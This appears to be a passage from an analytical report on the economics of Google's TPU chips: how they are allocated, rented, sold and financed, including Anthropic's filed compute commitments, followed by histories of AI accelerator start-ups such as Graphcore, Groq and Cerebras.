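Common explanations for the slow start are that the chips and their software didn't suit outsiders and that Google kept scarce chips for itself. Reuters' *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* (2025) supports both. Its sources blamed the TPU's poor fit with PyTorch, and it reported that Alphabet kept most TPUs for itself until 2022, when the cloud unit won control of the group that sells them and the cloud unit's allocation rose sharply. In 2023 Google also moved the engineers who design the chips into the cloud unit, according to The Information's *Google’s Cloud Unit Gains Key AI Chip Team to Compete With Microsoft*.

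Prices help separate the two. Google cut the price of the second-generation board by 31%, sold interruptible time at 30% of the full rate, and gave chips to researchers, as a seller does when it has capacity to spare. If outsiders had wanted more TPUs than Google would release, it could have charged more for them. After October 2022, however, Google raised the price of second-generation TPUs, which The Next Platform found surprising for a chip that was seven years old by 2024. The increase suggests demand had caught up with supply around the time ChatGPT came out.

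The evidence from prices has weaknesses. Google may have had plenty of old chips and too few new ones. Free access also taught researchers to use Google's tools, so Google might have offered it even when chips were scarce. List prices don't show the terms of the large contracts.

Early renters whose engineers could write software for the TPU were able to get thousands of chips, as Apple did. For most others, the obstacle was software, because the 2018 beta supported only TensorFlow. Google promised PyTorch support that October (Fortune, 2018), but most PyTorch users were still waiting for a version they liked when Google's cloud unit took over TPU sales.

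The two causes also reinforced each other. Patel and colleagues found that Google's own teams got the best tools because they used nearly all the chips. With few outside customers, the cloud unit had a weak case for more chips. A newcomer that builds a chip for its own use and plans to sell it later can face the same problem, because it would have to pay for software for outside customers before it had any.

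Google has been short of computing capacity since 2022. Woo and Liu reported in *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* that the shortage had forced Google Cloud to turn down deals with outside customers. It has also hurt Google's own researchers. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," meaning research, search and the cloud unit, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said in Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

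Bloomberg describes how Google allocated its chips before and after the shortage. At Google Brain, one of the company's two AI laboratories until 2023, each researcher received credits to buy computing in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Now researchers who want a lot of computing are more likely to get it if their project might improve the next Gemini model. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research for about three months, according to Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, and some people gave up their projects.

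Dai left to found a start-up, partly because a paying customer can rely on the computing it has bought. Google told Bloomberg that it uses a "rigorous" process to balance customers' needs against long-term research. But Google can't make that choice for chips it has already rented out under long contracts. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, criticize the company for selling computing to Gemini's strongest competitors with no way of getting it back. In their view, Google gave up its own chance of leading in AI for quick growth in its cloud business. Google continued to release Gemini models after they wrote this, and the rents help pay for the next chips. Their point about long contracts still applies to any AI laboratory that makes its own chips and is considering renting some out.

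### How much goes to outsiders

Alphabet's finance chief gave the best available measure in March 2026. About half of the company's machine-learning computing that year, or a little more, would go to Google Cloud. That includes GPUs as well as TPUs. With TPUs at three-quarters of Google's capacity, as Epoch AI estimated, a Cloud share of 50% allows a rough calculation:

- If Google Cloud used all of the GPUs, it would use 25 of the 75 points that TPUs supply, or a third of them.
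- If it used none of the GPUs, it would use 50 of the 75 points, or two-thirds.

Between a third and two-thirds of Google's TPU capacity serves its cloud business. Outside customers program only part of that, because Google Cloud's share also covers running Gemini for API customers and running Google's office software.

### Selling answers instead of chips

Customers who call Gemini through an API use TPUs without compiling programs for them, and they far outnumber the customers who rent the chips. Haranas reports that more than 2,600 customers had each used at least 100 billion Gemini tokens over the previous 12 months, and about 75 had each used at least 10 trillion.

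Most of them would be badly served by a rented TPU. Suppose a customer needs 100 billion tokens a year from the 397-billion-weight model that SemiAnalysis tested. At the speed measured there, 9,364 tokens a second for each Ironwood chip, this is about a third of a year's work for one chip. But the weights alone need at least three chips, so the machine would stand idle 89% of the time. At the list price:

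3 chips × 8,760 hours × $12 ≈ $315,000 a year, or about $3.15 per million tokens

A fully used machine at the same hourly price would produce a million tokens for about $0.36. Google can come much closer to that cost because it fills each machine with many customers' requests. The figures for Gemini will differ, but sharing any large model among small customers saves money in the same way.

Google can also earn more from a chip by using it to serve an API than by renting it out. Kan and colleagues estimate that customers were sending 22 billion tokens a minute through the Gemini API in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10 billion at the end of 2025, and that Gemini had annualized revenue of $12 billion. At SemiAnalysis's measured speed, 39,000 Ironwood chips could handle that traffic. Real services run well below such speeds because users want quick answers and demand varies through the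 day. At a tenth of that speed, Gemini would need about 390,000 chips, and each would bring in about $31,000 a year, compared with $14,000 a year if rented out at $1.60 an hour.

This comparison is rough because the revenue estimate may include sales outside the API, and Google has to pay for training Gemini out of the difference. Earning that difference also depends on having a model that people want. Google sells other companies' models on its platform, so it still earns something when a Google Cloud customer prefers Claude to Gemini. Kan and colleagues credit much of the platform's growth in 2026 to models such as Claude.

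The API also brings in other business. Google Cloud's chief executive told investors that customers who build agents with Gemini also buy ordinary computing, storage and databases for them, since an agent needs somewhere to keep its memories and data. Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double the figure a year earlier, and Google said that growth was very strong even without sales of TPU systems.

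### What a newcomer without a cloud lacks

A new chip maker can also sell access to open models running on its own chips, but a cloud company offering the same service starts with several advantages.

Google already has cloud customers with accounts, security approvals and data in its storage, so they can try a new model in a few minutes. A new hardware maker has to win each customer separately, and many large companies take months to approve a supplier. If a model runs badly on TPUs, Google can keep the customer by offering an Nvidia GPU on the same bill, whereas the customer of a one-chip company has to go elsewhere. Offering GPUs also lets Google hold back a new TPU until its software is ready.

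Google can also fill idle chips more easily than a start-up can. At Google's estimated cost of $1.28 per chip per hour, 10,000 unused Ironwood chips cost it about $307,000 a day. Google can sell spare hours at a discount to customers who accept interruptions, as it did with its second-generation chips. A start-up has few such customers, and idle chips in its first year count against it with investors and suppliers.

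The obvious remedy is to put the chips in another company's cloud, but Amazon and Microsoft, which have the most customers, design their own chips and would be buying from a competitor. Smaller cloud companies need ways to stand out, but Patel and colleagues expected some of them to have to choose between hosting TPUs and getting Nvidia's latest chips. A start-up would be asking them to take the same risk for a chip with far less of a record than Google's.

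## Selling TPU systems outside Google's own cloud

Google has also begun asking other companies to host its chips. According to Ghoshal, Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, 11 years after it first installed TPUs in its own.

Selling TPU systems helps Google get around its shortage of electrical power, because the buyer supplies the building, the power and the money, but Google gives up years of rental income. In October 2026, Google said it was distributing TPUs more widely because demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can supply, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

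### Who owns the machine

The owner of a TPU, and the company that loses money if nobody uses it, depend on how it reaches the customer.

| Route | Who owns the machine | Who pays if it stands idle | Who is left with an outdated chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in Google's cloud | Google | Google, or the customer during a contract | Google, once contracts end |
| Sold into the customer's data center | The customer | The customer | The customer |
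| Leased through Broadcom | Broadcom, or a company that investors set up to own the chips | The customer, for the length of the lease | The owner and its lenders, with Broadcom covering part of the debt |
| Resold by Oracle, from 2027 | Oracle | Oracle, or its customer during a contract | Oracle |
| Resold by Crux AI | Crux AI | Crux AI, or its customer during a contract | Crux AI's investors and lenders |

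Meta is the best-known company running TPUs in its own buildings. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that Meta was using them to serve AI models in production, three years after its managers canceled its earlier TPU contracts. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, named no customers and gave no terms when she announced the first deliveries, so it isn't clear whether Meta bought its machines or leases them. Either way, Meta has to power and cool them and find workloads to run on them.

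For the leases, investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one set of assets. It borrows money, buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. Lenders might hesitate to rely on a young AI company for that much rent, so Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced one such vehicle through four other companies' filings and found about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. According to Forkast, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the vehicles, and the safest part of the debt carries Broadcom's credit rating.

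An Anthropic subsidiary also leases equipment from Broadcom, under a contract that took effect on March 31, 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are formal promises to repay, in place of the quarterly fees. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of rent that Anthropic put off for three years would become about $1.31 billion.

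Broadcom therefore earns money by making TPUs and also carries much of the risk that Anthropic can't pay for them. If the guarantees and the notes cover different machines, its exposure could reach $71 billion. Analysts at the bank Mizuho, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated Broadcom's AI revenue from Anthropic at $21 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, or $63 billion in total.

Anthropic itself owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed for future capacity were worth about $321.4 billion at the end of June (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

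### Oracle and Crux AI

Oracle (2026) announced on October 27 that it would offer TPUs through its own cloud. Oracle, which sells databases and business software, is the first of Google's big cloud rivals to do so. It plans to offer both TPU 8t and TPU 8i from 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by The Information that Oracle is buying the chips and that the users will be large customers Oracle shares with Google. EconoTimes reports that Oracle intends to add capacity over several years but has disclosed neither the amount nor the price.

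Oracle is taking Google's whole TPU system, not only the processors. CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026) reports that the TPUs will communicate through Google's chip-to-chip links and optical switches, and that Oracle's network will connect the resulting pods to the rest of its data centers.

Crux AI, a newer company, is backed by Blackstone, according to 财联社's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026). It is probably the TPU cloud that Blackstone and Google announced in May 2026. Google's *Blackstone will create a new TPU cloud* reports that Blackstone is initially investing $5 billion, Google is supplying TPUs, software and services, and the partners expect 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

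Blackstone owns most of that venture, and borrowing brings the total to about $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*. If the owners put in only Blackstone's $5 billion, the assets could lose a fifth of their value before the lenders lost anything. Google would earn money from the machines while Blackstone and the lenders paid for most of them.

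Vahdat told an interviewer that Google would not be the only distributor of the technology, and 财联社 reported on December 2 that Google expects to sign more resellers.

### Adding up Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has by far the largest known contracts. In October 2025 it agreed to take up to a million TPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, 400,000 of these were to be sold through Broadcom in finished racks and 600,000 rented from Google. In spring 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom, which it called its most significant computing commitment so far. Tom's Hardware put the agreement at 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027.

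The dollar amounts became public on October 26, when the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company gives American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Parekh takes three figures from it:

| Contract | Amount | Is it all for TPUs? | Has Anthropic committed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Yes | Yes |
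| Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | Anthropic doesn't say | Yes |
| TPU computing from Google and other providers, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | Yes | No, this is an estimate |

The total depends on the last row:

- Low: 161.2 + 114.5 + 125 = $400.7 billion
- High: 161.2 + 114.5 + 150 = $425.7 billion

Parekh therefore describes Anthropic as betting about $400 billion on TPUs, a fair figure for everything that could go to them. The total falls to between $286 billion and $311 billion without the Google Cloud contract, which may also cover GPUs, storage and ordinary computing. Only the $161.2 billion of leases is both signed and certain to be for TPUs.

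Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 and raised the Google Cloud figure to $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the other two items stayed the same, the range is now $407.5 billion to $432.5 billion. In the same amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases. The Broadcom leases and the Google Cloud contract together make up about $282.5 billion of that total, a little under a third.

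Fortune gives a lower figure for the leases, $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If both figures describe the same leases, interest could account for the $36 billion gap. Five equal yearly payments totaling $161.2 billion would repay a debt of $125.2 billion at about 9% interest, the rate on Broadcom's notes.

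Anthropic can't easily get out of its Google Cloud contract, which runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and requires it to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Sean calculates an average of about $16.5 billion a year. At the estimated price of $1.60 per chip-hour, that would rent about 1.2 million Ironwood chips around the clock, twice the 600,000 that Anthropic agreed to rent from Google in 2025. The number will be lower if some of the money goes to other services.

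Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is less firm because it comes with cancellation rights or depends on related agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Sean also points out that cloud companies earn the money only as they deliver the computing, so a late data center delays the revenue.

Anthropic reported spending $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year ones. That difference helps explain why it signs such long contracts. They also help the seller, which can order memory and packaging with less risk of ending up with too much.

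### OpenAI's reported plan

In the same week as the Oracle announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. Nobody has published the price or the quantity. According to Parekh, OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its largest models for TPUs, in both training and inference. The job listing makes the plan more believable, because OpenAI would not have needed to advertise the role if it only wanted a better offer from Nvidia.

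According to Parekh, OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025, then made a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The new plan could end the same way, especially since Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips.

### What Google has sold so far

Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, up 103% from $15.16 billion a year earlier. Google said TPU systems contributed meaningfully to that growth but gave no amount. Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, added that growth without them was "very, very strong", Haranas reports. Because Google had no system sales a year earlier, a guess at that underlying growth gives an estimate of the sales:

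| Growth of the rest of Google Cloud | TPU system sales in the quarter |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.9 billion |
| 80% | $3.4 billion |
| 60% | $6.4 billion |

The upper rows fit better with Kurian's statement that the cloud platform brought in the vast majority of revenue. In July, Ashkenazi said that Google expected to record more revenue from TPU orders in 2027 than in 2026, so the third-quarter figure probably reflects only the first deliveries.

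Revenue may also vary more from quarter to quarter. Renting out a TPU brings in revenue over years, while a large delivery can bring in most of its revenue at once. Google Cloud could therefore report fast growth in a quarter with many deliveries and slower growth in the next, even if demand stayed the same.

Google executives have put the number of TPU customers at about 100, though their counts differ slightly. In late October, Kurian spoke of over 100 "significant" customers. On November 9, Vahdat wrote of "nearly 100 customers", among them AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. The total should be larger than the number of significant customers, so the two executives probably used different definitions or rounded the same number differently.

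Nvidia still sells on a much larger scale. Parekh's newsletter includes one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive wrote that OpenAI alone had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that is $120 billion a year from one customer, only slightly less than the forecast for all TPU sales in 2028. It is also 1.4 to 1.5 times the total Anthropic might spend on TPUs. Nvidia's chief executive had good reason to emphasize the size of OpenAI's commitment, and the TPU figure is only a forecast. But if TPU sales do reach that level, Google will be a large second supplier rather than a replacement for Nvidia.

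### Depending on one buyer

Google may have 100 customers, but a few matter far more than the rest. Anthropic's minimum payments average $16.5 billion a year, about 13% of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue. That excludes Anthropic's leases through Broadcom.

Anthropic can pay its bills for now. On September 30 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, against $69.8 billion of commitments due in the following 12 months. But at the third-quarter rate, its revenue for those 12 months would be about $68 billion, and it also has salaries and other costs to pay. It therefore needs to keep growing or keep raising money.

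Anthropic's demand for computing is also less certain than its contracts suggest. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and it estimated that less than a third went to serving Claude's customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The rest was mostly research and development. Research can bring in future customers, but companies cut it first when money runs short. If Anthropic did so, it would still owe the minimum payments, and it might leave many TPUs idle, try to renegotiate, or both.

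Broadcom and the lenders would then own chips that few other companies could use. A used GPU has many possible buyers because most AI software already runs on it. The owner of a used TPU would have to find one of the roughly 100 organizations that know how to program it, or rely on TorchTPU to attract others. Google is short of computing capacity and might take the machines, but at a low price because the owner would have few other buyers.

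### Google as investor and competitor

Google also invests in Anthropic, and the contracts give it several ways to invest more. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though Forlini puts Google's potential financing at $20 billion. EconoTimes reports an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price. Google has not exercised the option, and any purchase would reduce the remainder of a separate Google financing facility by the same amount.

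Some of Google's money may therefore come back to it as payment for computing. This makes Anthropic's contracts weaker evidence that customers prefer TPUs, since a supplier offering billions of dollars in funding can win orders that its chip alone would not. But even $30 billion is only about a quarter of what Anthropic must pay Google Cloud, so most of the money has to come from customers and other investors. Google's funding also can't fully explain why Anthropic wants so many TPUs, because Amazon has offered Anthropic financing too, $15 billion by Forlini's count, and Microsoft has invested as well.

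The revenue targets protect Google because it can withhold the money if Anthropic's growth stalls, which is when Anthropic would find its minimum payments hardest to meet. If Anthropic grows as planned, Google provides the money and owns part of a successful company.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all build models that compete with Gemini. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. Pichai gave some grounds for the first worry in July, when he told investors that Google's top priority was keeping enough computing to compete in developing advanced AI, and that it would sell TPU systems as its supply and its own needs allowed.

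A customer can reduce this risk by having the machines outside Google's cloud, because Google can't take back a TPU that sits in Meta's data center or belongs to Anthropic's landlord. Anthropic does this through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing. The customer would still depend on Google for compiler updates and for its place in the queue for the next generation of chips. Google gives up chips that its own researchers want, and competitors may use them to build better models than Gemini.

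### What large buyers want from a new supplier

Start-ups used to compete mainly with Nvidia for customers who were willing to buy something else. Those customers can now buy a finished TPU system that has run Gemini for years and supports PyTorch, and they can choose between Google, Oracle and Crux AI. Google is also paying more attention to what outsiders need. *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Vahdat as saying that businesses had asked for chips that could handle very long contexts and regulated customers for special encryption. Google responded with TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx, entering two specialties that a start-up might have hoped to build a business on.

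The same contracts show that large buyers want more than two suppliers. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, which it says lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best (CRN, *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*). OpenAI buys from Nvidia and AMD, uses chips from Amazon and the start-up Cerebras, and has its own chip on the way. Oracle is adding TPUs, Cerebras's chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño to its cloud.

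Buyers with several suppliers also find it easier to add another. Anthropic has built software that decides which chips should run each job in which cloud, and it says this took years of heavy investment. A company with such software can start by using a new chip only for the kind of work it does especially well, and send everything else elsewhere. The new chip still needs fast kernels for that work, but the customer's whole business doesn't depend on them.

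A start-up would find the financing harder to match. Broadcom guaranteed 83% of the debt used to supply Anthropic with about $35 billion of TPUs. No start-up has the credit rating to make such a guarantee worth anything to lenders, and a newcomer might not survive its first customer default. It could ask the customer to pay in advance, but a buyer that can lease TPUs on credit has little reason to agree unless the new chip is much better for its work.

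Oracle may be a more realistic partner for a new chip maker. It has data centers, customers and the credit to buy chips, and unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft it doesn't have an AI accelerator of its own to protect. It has already agreed to host one start-up's chips. A new chip maker would have to persuade Oracle that Oracle's customers will ask for the chip, which is easier if one of them already uses it.

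## What happened to the AI chip start-ups

Cerebras, whose chips Oracle has agreed to host, was founded in 2016, the year Google announced the TPU, as were Graphcore, Groq, Habana and Tenstorrent. On the figures from Jouppi and colleagues, the first $1.5 billion of investment averaged about $33 million for each of 45 start-ups, and the later $3 billion a year averaged under $30 million a year for each of more than 100 companies. VBsemi estimates that designing one 7-nanometer chip costs $249 million. A start-up that raised only the average could afford to make a small chip on an older process, or to design a chip but not manufacture it.

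The best-known companies raised much more, though counts of their funding can differ widely. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) puts Groq's total at about $3.3 billion, the figure used in the table, while other counts come to about $1.8 billion.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Design bet | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | 2014 | about $25 million | A training chip with HBM | Intel bought it in 2016 and dropped its chips in 2020 |
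| Habana | 2016 | about $120 million | Training chips joined by ordinary Ethernet | Intel bought it in 2019 and missed its sales target in 2024 |
| Graphcore | 2016 | about $700 million | Many small processors with memory on the chip | SoftBank has owned it since 2024 |
| Groq | 2016 | about $3.3 billion | On-chip memory, with a compiler that times every step | Licensed its technology to Nvidia, and still runs a cloud service |
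| Cerebras | 2016 | about $2.8 billion before it went public | One chip the size of a whole wafer | Public company, growing and losing money |
| Tenstorrent | 2016 | about $1 billion | Cheaper memory and open software | Reported to be in talks about a sale |
| d-Matrix | 2019 | about $450 million | Arithmetic inside on-chip memory | In full production since June |
| Etched | 2022 | $1.9 billion | Transformers alone, later inference in general | Delivered its first rack in July |
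| MatX | 2022 | more than $600 million | Language models, with both on-chip memory and HBM | Plans to ship in 2027 |
| Taalas | 2023 | about $220 million | One model wired permanently into each chip | AMD bought it |

### Intel's two purchases

Intel had money, factories and a sales force that already dealt with every large buyer of computers. In August 2016, less than three months after Google's announcement, it agreed to buy Nervana, reportedly for about $400 million. It spent far more on later deals, including about $15 billion for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems for cars.

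When Intel bought Nervana, the start-up had software and a chip design but no finished chip. Intel launched a commercial training chip from the project only in November 2019, when Google already had two generations of training TPUs in service. A month later Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana, which had a working training chip, and early in 2020 it stopped developing Nervana's. Too few customers had run the Nervana chip for anyone to judge how good it was. It failed because it took so long to reach customers that a design begun for the 2016 market had to compete in 2019.

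Habana's chips, called Gaudi, had a better start. They connect through Ethernet, so a customer could build a cluster with switches from several suppliers. Amazon began renting them out in 2021. In the June 2023 round of MLPerf's public training tests, 384 Gaudi 2 chips finished a test based on GPT-3 in 311 minutes. Nvidia was the only other chipmaker to enter that test. By November, Intel's engineers had added 8-bit arithmetic to the software, and the same number of chips took 154 minutes. The hardware evidently worked, but the earlier software had limited it to about half that speed.

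Intel aimed for $500 million in Gaudi sales in 2024. At its list price of $125,000 for a kit of eight Gaudi 3 chips, or about $15,600 each, that meant selling about 32,000 chips, close to the minimum needed to recover a $1 billion design cost even for a good chip. In October 2024, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that the company would miss the target. He blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that customers found hard to use.

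Customers also had reason to hold back from buying Gaudi, because they would have had little time to recover the cost of porting their software. Intel had already said that Gaudi 3's successor would be a GPU of a different design, and in January 2025 it decided not to sell that chip at all.

Intel also had no in-house demand for either chip, so it first had to win over an outside customer, and its wealth didn't help much with that.

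### Graphcore's memory problem

Graphcore, based in Bristol, England, designed its chips well for the networks of 2016. Its second chip, from 2020, had 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, and a model that fits entirely on the chip never has to wait for outside memory. At one byte per weight, the largest of the six networks that Google was running when Graphcore started would have filled a ninth of that space.

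Then the models grew. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each:

350 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 390 chips

That many chips would hold only the weights. Graphcore attached slower, ordinary memory to its machines for larger models, which brought back the bandwidth limit the design was meant to remove. TPU v4 systems easily beat Graphcore's even on networks that were small by later standards.

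Microsoft invested in Graphcore and offered its chips through the Azure cloud from 2019, but later stopped offering them. In 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million. Investors had valued it at about $2.8 billion two years earlier. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that controls the chip designer Arm, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than investors had put in.

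It is hard to separate the effects of the memory and the software. A customer with a large model would have had to divide it among hundreds of chips, each with more than a thousand processors to program, and Graphcore had few customers its engineers could learn from to make that easier. The company had a manufacturer, a famous partner and plenty of money, so supply and funding don't explain the outcome.

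### Groq and the sale of speed

Groq made much the same choice about memory but used even less of it. Each of its first chips has 230 megabytes of memory and no HBM. The chip can load 80 trillion bytes a second and do 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 9 operations per byte loaded. Each 8-bit weight needs two operations per token, so a batch of about five tokens keeps the multipliers busy, compared with 316 for Ironwood. Such small batches let the chip answer each user very quickly.

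Groq's design needs a huge number of chips to hold a large model. At one byte per weight, the 397-billion-weight model in SemiAnalysis's tests would need about 1,700 Groq chips but could fit on two TPU 8i chips. Few companies wanted to buy and install a machine that large, and Groq sold little hardware in its first years.

Groq's fortunes improved early in 2024, when it opened a public website where anyone could try an open language model on its chips. Artificial Analysis measured 241 tokens a second for each user on a model with 70 billion weights, more than twice the speed of any other provider it tracked. Developers could use GroqCloud, the paid service, without porting any software, so the obstacle that hurt Gaudi hardly mattered. In mid-2025, however, The Information reported that Groq had cut its sales forecast for the year from more than $2 billion to about $500 million because it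 lacked data-center space.

In December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president were joining Nvidia. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use the technology and license it to others. But roughly 90% of the staff went to Nvidia, and The Decoder calls the deal a takeover in disguise. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) compares the deal with earlier ones, including Microsoft's agreement to pay about $650 million to use the start-up Inflection's models and hire most of its staff. Some Inflection investors got back one and a half times their money.

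Press reports valued the Groq deal at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report, as summarized in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), lists $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. The $3 billion difference may be the Nvidia stock that employees received for shares they hadn't yet earned. Nvidia still owed $3.96 billion in late April (Nvidia, 2026).

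Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the assets it can list separately. Accountants count a skilled workforce as goodwill, so the split suggests that Nvidia was buying engineers at least as much as a chip. Goodwill also covers the gains Nvidia expected from combining the technology with its own products and from no longer competing with Ross.

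Groq's investors did very well. Its last funding round, in the autumn of 2025, valued the company at almost $7 billion. If the $17 billion was divided in proportion to shares, investors in that round received about 2.4 times what they had put in a few months earlier.

Nvidia's later conduct is fairly good evidence that Groq's chip worked. Nvidia's engineers could examine the design closely, and the company has since added a Groq-based accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX, to its Vera Rubin range, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue*. An analyst quoted by Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building*, interpreted the deal as insurance, because nobody yet knew which kind of hardware would be cheapest for inference and Nvidia wanted to own several.

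Groq has only its cloud business left, under a new chief executive. Jungco (2026) reports in *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal* that it raised $650 million in June 2026 to expand. Most of its engineers have left, so it will struggle to design another generation of chips by itself.

### Cerebras after going public

Cerebras makes each chip from a single square about as large as a wafer can hold, with 58 times the area of a big conventional processor. Every wafer has defects, so the design includes spare cores and wiring that routes around defective ones. The third version, from 2024, holds 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. By Cerebras's peak figures, it does only about 6 operations for each byte it can load, so it too works well on small batches.

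In May 2025 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, timed Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights, on several services. Cerebras delivered about 2,500 tokens a second to each user, and Nvidia's own Blackwell machine delivered about 1,000. The test didn't cover cost, and Cerebras needs about ten of its wafer-sized chips to hold the weights of a model that size in 8-bit numbers.

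For years Cerebras depended on one buyer, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi that supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. An American national-security review of G42's investment then delayed Cerebras's first attempt to go public. Cerebras gained a much larger customer in January 2026, when OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from it over three years, and it went public later that year.

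Its business has also changed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that sales of machines fell while sales of computing time more than tripled:

| Revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and other services | $39 million | $142 million |
| Hardware | $97 million | $69 million |
| Total | $136 million | $211 million |

The growth is expensive. Cerebras's gross margin was only 20%, while analysts had expected 35.7%, and its operating expenses were $266.2 million (Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026)). That implies an operating loss of about $224 million, although $155 million of its costs were share-based pay. A company that sells computing time has to equip data centers before customers pay to use them, which probably explains part of the thin margin.

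Cerebras also gives some customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. It deducted $36.4 million from the quarter's revenue to account for them. Revenue would otherwise have been about $247 million, so the warrants acted as a discount of about 15%.

Despite the loss, Cerebras's share price rose 17%, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026). The chief executive said revenue from the Microsoft deal could begin in the first quarter of 2027, in an interview cited by EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Cerebras expects 2026 revenue of between $940 million and $960 million by its preferred measure, which excludes certain items.

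Cerebras has come further as an independent company than any other start-up from 2016. Nvidia, however, expects sales of up to $428 billion this year (Martin, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*), about 450 times Cerebras's. Cerebras found a job at which its chip is clearly better, and it spares customers the work of porting their code, but it has yet to show that it can do this at a profit.

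### The second wave bets on inference

Most newer start-ups have followed Groq and Cerebras rather than Nvidia. They design chips for inference, where a buyer can start with one rack, and many keep a large part of each model in on-chip memory.

Etched has attracted the most money. Its three founders started it on the theory that Transformers would dominate AI and that a chip made only for Transformers would run them more cheaply. Kleiner Perkins, one of its investors, says this theory later widened to inference in general, and the company now advertises that its machines run models that aren't Transformers. This retreat from the original idea is sensible, because customers' models may change while the chips are still in service.

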